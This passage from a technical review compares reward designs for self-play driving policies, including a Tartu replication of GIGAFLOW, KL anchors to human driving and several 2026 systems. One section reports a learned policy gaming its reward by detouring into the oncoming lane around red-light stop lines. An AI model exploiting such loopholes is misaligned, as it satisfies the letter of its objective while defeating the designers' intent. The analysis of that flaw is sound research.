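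Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, roughly a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, for 8 to 10 days on one GPU. The first, Deep Sets, condenses each type of input into a short summary. The second, a Transformer, relates every road user and road segment to every other. It runs more slowly, so it collected only 57 years of driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets and 9,500 for GIGAFLOW. For the tests, the team set all penalties to the highest values used in training.

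On three sets of CARLA routes, the two networks had Driving Scores (DS) between 17 and 30, while GIGAFLOW had scores between 92 and 99. The table shows the Transformer's results, with infractions given as CARLA's rates.

| Routes | DS | Route completion | Red lights | Stop signs | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing routes | 29 | 84 | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| LAV | 17 | 80 | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
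| longest6 | 23 | 67 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Infractions lowered the Transformer's score by 44 to 63 points. Most of the recorded infractions were for running red lights and stop signs, and few were crashes. The Transformer hit other vehicles about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's policy did. Deep Sets, by contrast, completed only 36 to 56% of its routes.

### Lanes, right of way and crosswalks

The team also built 128 test scenes on the Tartu map in which the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane. The Transformer changed to the correct lane in 127 of them, although for left turns it often did so only one to three seconds before the turn. It probably learned this rule from its goals. The simulator places waypoints along a legal route, and a car has to pass within 3 metres of each one, so turning from the wrong lane risks missing waypoints.

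The reward gives no such support to right of way. In 63 scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, and the one on the side road faced a stop line that legally required it to give way. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes and the car on the side road in only 41%. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene, where the car on the side road began to give way. The cars had learned to settle who goes first, apparently without using the stop lines.

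The car stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was walking across, the car gave way in 85% of scenes, passing behind the pedestrian in 71% and stopping before the crosswalk in 14%. In the other 15%, it crossed in front of the pedestrian. Passing behind makes sense for a policy trained to reach its waypoint without hitting anything. Nothing in the reward favours stopping for someone who is still on the pavement.

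### Missing terms, loopholes and unfamiliar roads

The stop-sign violations come from a term missing from the reward. The team reviewed 117 violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to, and in another 24% it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. A penalty for not stopping, such as CaRL's, would address the first two groups and is easy to write. Giving way is harder to reward, and the team has not found a general method for deciding whether a car yielded at a line.

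The reward includes a term for red lights, but it does not quite capture what its designers intended. Of 110 red-light violations, about 84% happened when the light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as an infraction if the car has not yet fully entered the junction, whereas the training reward checks only whether the car touches the line while the light is red. These cases lower the score, but they reflect the mismatch between the two definitions more than reckless driving.

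In the other 16%, the car avoided the red-light penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the stop line, which covers only the lanes that enter the junction. The reward discourages driving against traffic, but the penalty is smaller. With the test weights, a second in the oncoming lane subtracts about 0.25 points, the value of one waypoint, while crossing the line on red subtracts 1 point. In half of the weight draws during training, the same second subtracts at most 0.025 points, so many drivers could practise the detour with almost no penalty. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

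More training with the same reward may not close the loophole, because the detour earns more reward than the violation. Yet GIGAFLOW's policy ran very few red lights under a rule that the Tartu team believes is very similar to its own, and nobody has explained the difference. One possible explanation is that the lights are off in half of Tartu's training episodes, compared with a fifth of GIGAFLOW's.

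The policy also failed in ways unrelated to traffic rules, leaving its route in 45% of the CARLA scenarios and getting stuck in 17%. Some of the stuck cars had stopped halfway round a tight turn with enough room to finish it. The team suspects that such turns were unfamiliar, because its networks, unlike GIGAFLOW's, were never trained on CARLA's maps. Other cars got stuck when they met an oncoming vehicle while overtaking. Both vehicles braked, and neither moved out of the way. Self-play may have trained the policy to rely on more cooperation than CARLA's scripted drivers offer.

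The size of the networks, the amount of training and the maps all differ from GIGAFLOW's, so the study cannot isolate the effect of each. But the amount of driving experience alone is not decisive, because the Transformer trained on an eleventh as much driving as Deep Sets and completed far more of its routes.

Randomizing the reward weights cannot add a missing rule, because it only varies the importance of existing terms. For those terms, it works as intended. Late in the Transformer's training, drivers with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions. If collisions did not depend on the weights, they would have been involved in 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This is direct evidence that the weights change how much risk a driver takes. GIGAFLOW's own experiment with 200 settings did not provide such direct evidence.

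### Thirty minutes of human driving

Instead of writing a term for every convention, Cornelisse and colleagues let recorded drivers supply the missing preferences. They first train an anchor, a network that looks at a scene and predicts what a human driver would do next. It learns from 200 recorded drives of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. They then freeze the anchor and train a second network by self-play with their sparse reward for goals and infractions. Training minimises

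$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)$$

where τ is the anchor, π the policy, o what the car observes, and λ = 0.075. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

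Suppose the anchor brakes with a probability of 80% and otherwise drives on. A policy that brakes with a probability of 70% then has a divergence of 0.03, and one that brakes with a probability of 20% has a divergence of 0.83. The penalty is therefore almost zero for drifting a little from human habits, but much larger for reversing them.

The KL penalty keeps the design simple in that it is one term with one weight, but it otherwise resembles the old composite rewards. It is added to the rest of the objective at every step, and it describes how to drive, covering speed, distance and steering together. Roach's rule-based target speed had the same role, but it gave one correct speed, while the anchor gives a range of plausible actions. The anchor's flaws also do less harm. The 30-minute anchor by itself completes only 37% of drives among replayed traffic, but the policy trained with it completes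 97%.

The next table shows how the amount of human driving affected results on 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A drive succeeds if it reaches the goal without colliding or leaving the road. All figures are percentages.

| Human driving used | Success | Collisions | Collisions at fault | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
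| 10 minutes | 94.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 96.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 97.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 97.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

With 30 minutes of human data, the policy caused a third as many collisions, the result the paper emphasises. But it also left the road more than twice as often, so its success rate hardly changed. The clearest gain is in driving style. The average drive lasted 64 steps instead of 38, much closer to the human pace, and the remaining collisions were milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% without human data to 2% with it.

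Cornelisse and colleagues also varied the number of recorded scenes used for self-play. They tested the policies on the 200 scenes where the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often, running each scene ten times. The figures are again percentages.

| Training scenes | Success, no human data | Success, 30 minutes | At fault, no human data | At fault, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.2 | 42.5 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
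| 100 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 29.9 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 86.8 | 89.7 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 89.1 | 92.6 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |

Variety of scenes raises success far more than human demonstrations do. Going from 10 scenes to 1,000 raises success by 56 points without demonstrations, while adding 30 minutes of demonstrations raises it by 12 points at most. Even that gain may overstate the effect of human habits when scenes are few, because the anchor was trained on 200 scenes and so carried information about roads that a policy trained on 10 or 100 had never seen. The 30 minutes also count only the driving that the policy imitates. The training scenes take their starting positions and goals from recorded traffic, and 50,000 scenes of nine seconds total 125 hours.

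Human data of this kind would not have fixed the Tartu policy's problems at traffic lights. The policy in this experiment receives road edges, lanes, painted lines and other road users as inputs, but no lights, stop signs or crosswalks, so it cannot learn to obey them however well people do so in the recordings. The team reports from videos that cars trained with the anchor keep larger gaps, cut in less and yield at intersections, but it gives no counts to compare with those from Tartu.

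The paper presents its method as an alternative to GIGAFLOW, which it says "required nine individually tuned reward terms". The evidence doesn't show that all nine were required, because GIGAFLOW's team never published a run with any of them removed.

### A traffic model as the source of human habits

*SPACeR* takes its human-like signal from a large pretrained model that predicts how traffic will move. At each step, this reference model sees the whole scene and assigns every car a probability for each of 200 short movements. The policy in training is about a fiftieth of its size and sees only its own surroundings. The task reward has the familiar terms for goals, collisions and leaving the road. The reference model then enters twice. The reward for each step gains a likelihood term,

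$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

and the training objective gains a KL penalty with weight β, this time computed as $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The order matters. Cornelisse's version is severe on a policy that rules out something people often do. This one is severe on a policy that often does something people hardly ever do.

The two additions overlap, as a line of algebra shows:

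$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \text{average of } \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) + H(\pi)$$

The average is over the policy's own actions, and H is the policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads its choices. So the KL penalty already rewards both likely actions and variety. If 60% of drivers go left and 40% go right, the likelihood term is highest for a policy that always goes left, while the KL penalty is lowest for one that splits 60 to 40.

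*SPACeR* tested the parts separately on the Waymo realism benchmark. The distance in the table is the average gap between simulated and recorded positions in whichever of several simulations came closest to the recording.

| Signals used in training | Realism | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.70 | 14.4 |
| Goal and likelihood | 0.69 | 21.1 |
| Goal and KL | 0.73 | 4.1 |
| Infractions and KL | 0.74 | 4.7 |
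| Infractions, KL and likelihood | 0.74 | 4.7 |

The likelihood term did not help, as the algebra would suggest. More surprisingly, the goal term was also unnecessary, and the objective works as well with three signals as with all five. Without those two terms, the reward consists only of penalties, and PPO trained on that kind of reward elsewhere learned to stand still. Here the KL term presumably keeps the cars moving, since the reference model predicts moving traffic. Dropping the goal suits simulated traffic, which only has to look realistic, but a car with a passenger still needs a destination.

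The reference model doesn't have to be very good. Training with a small one that had a realism of 0.64 still produced a policy that scored 0.73. Sensible driving can also score poorly on the benchmark. In one example from *SPACeR*, the simulated car got a low score because it drove straight on, staying on the road, where the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

Cornelisse and colleagues point out that *SPACeR*'s reference model learned from all 500,000 Waymo training scenes, and that pedestrians and cyclists replayed their recorded movements in the main experiments. The policy was therefore exposed to human behaviour through the replayed recordings as well as the reference model, which makes the anchor's effect hard to isolate. Cornelisse and colleagues avoid this in their own runs by letting the policy control every road user.

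### What the 2026 systems reward

Self-play systems built for cameras have mostly kept GIGAFLOW's many reward terms. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, present Gigapixel, a simulator that draws a simplified camera view for each car. Reinforcement learning from these images proved too slow for large networks, so they train a teacher on exact positions instead. The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on, with random weights as in GIGAFLOW. A camera-based student then drives all the cars in the simulator and learns to reproduce the path the teacher would have taken from each situation. The student receives no reward, so its training also lacks whatever the teacher's reward leaves out.

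The stronger of the two students does use a composite score. It proposes 64 paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score on a driving benchmark. On HUGSIM, a simulator reconstructed from real camera footage, this student scored 38.5, while the simpler student, which outputs a single path, scored 33.2. Rowe and colleagues trained the simpler student in three ways. It scored 33.2 with self-play, 30.1 with the same method when it controlled only one car, and 18.6 with plain imitation of fixed examples. The teacher's reward was the same in all of these comparisons, so they don't show how it affected the results.

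*TerraZero* uses no human demonstrations, yet reports that its policies learned to drive on the left where traffic does, without explicit supervision. The map may explain part of this, because real road maps record which way each lane runs. On the Waymo realism benchmark, it claims to beat other methods that use no demonstrations and to be competitive with the strongest self-play method that has a reference model. A reference model may therefore not be the only way to get realistic traffic, though comparing whole systems cannot show which component makes the traffic realistic.

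*Pictura* trains a policy directly from simplified camera images for 50 billion steps and lists its reward in full. The reward has eleven terms, which are GIGAFLOW's plus a penalty for driving more than 2 m/s over the speed limit. As written, the formula applies this penalty every tenth of a second with an average weight of 0.5, so one second of speeding subtracts 5 points. A crash at 10 m/s subtracts 2.5 points at the average weight, but it also halts the car for the rest of the episode. The main experiments change the policy's input and keep the reward fixed, so they do not show whether the speeding term, or any other, was needed.

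A policy may also break a rule because it cannot see the relevant signal. In medium traffic, the camera policy ran a red light in 5.8% of its drives, while a policy with the same reward that received the state of each light as data did so in 0.9%. *Pictura* suggests that the lights cover too few pixels, in which case a heavier penalty would have limited effect.

The restricted view also led the camera policy to learn a habit that no reward term describes. *Pictura* tested both policies hundreds of times by having each take over the same cars as they approached blind corners. The camera policy slowed down before it could see whether anything was coming, even when the road behind the corner was empty. The policy with exact data, whose data showed that the road was empty, accelerated.
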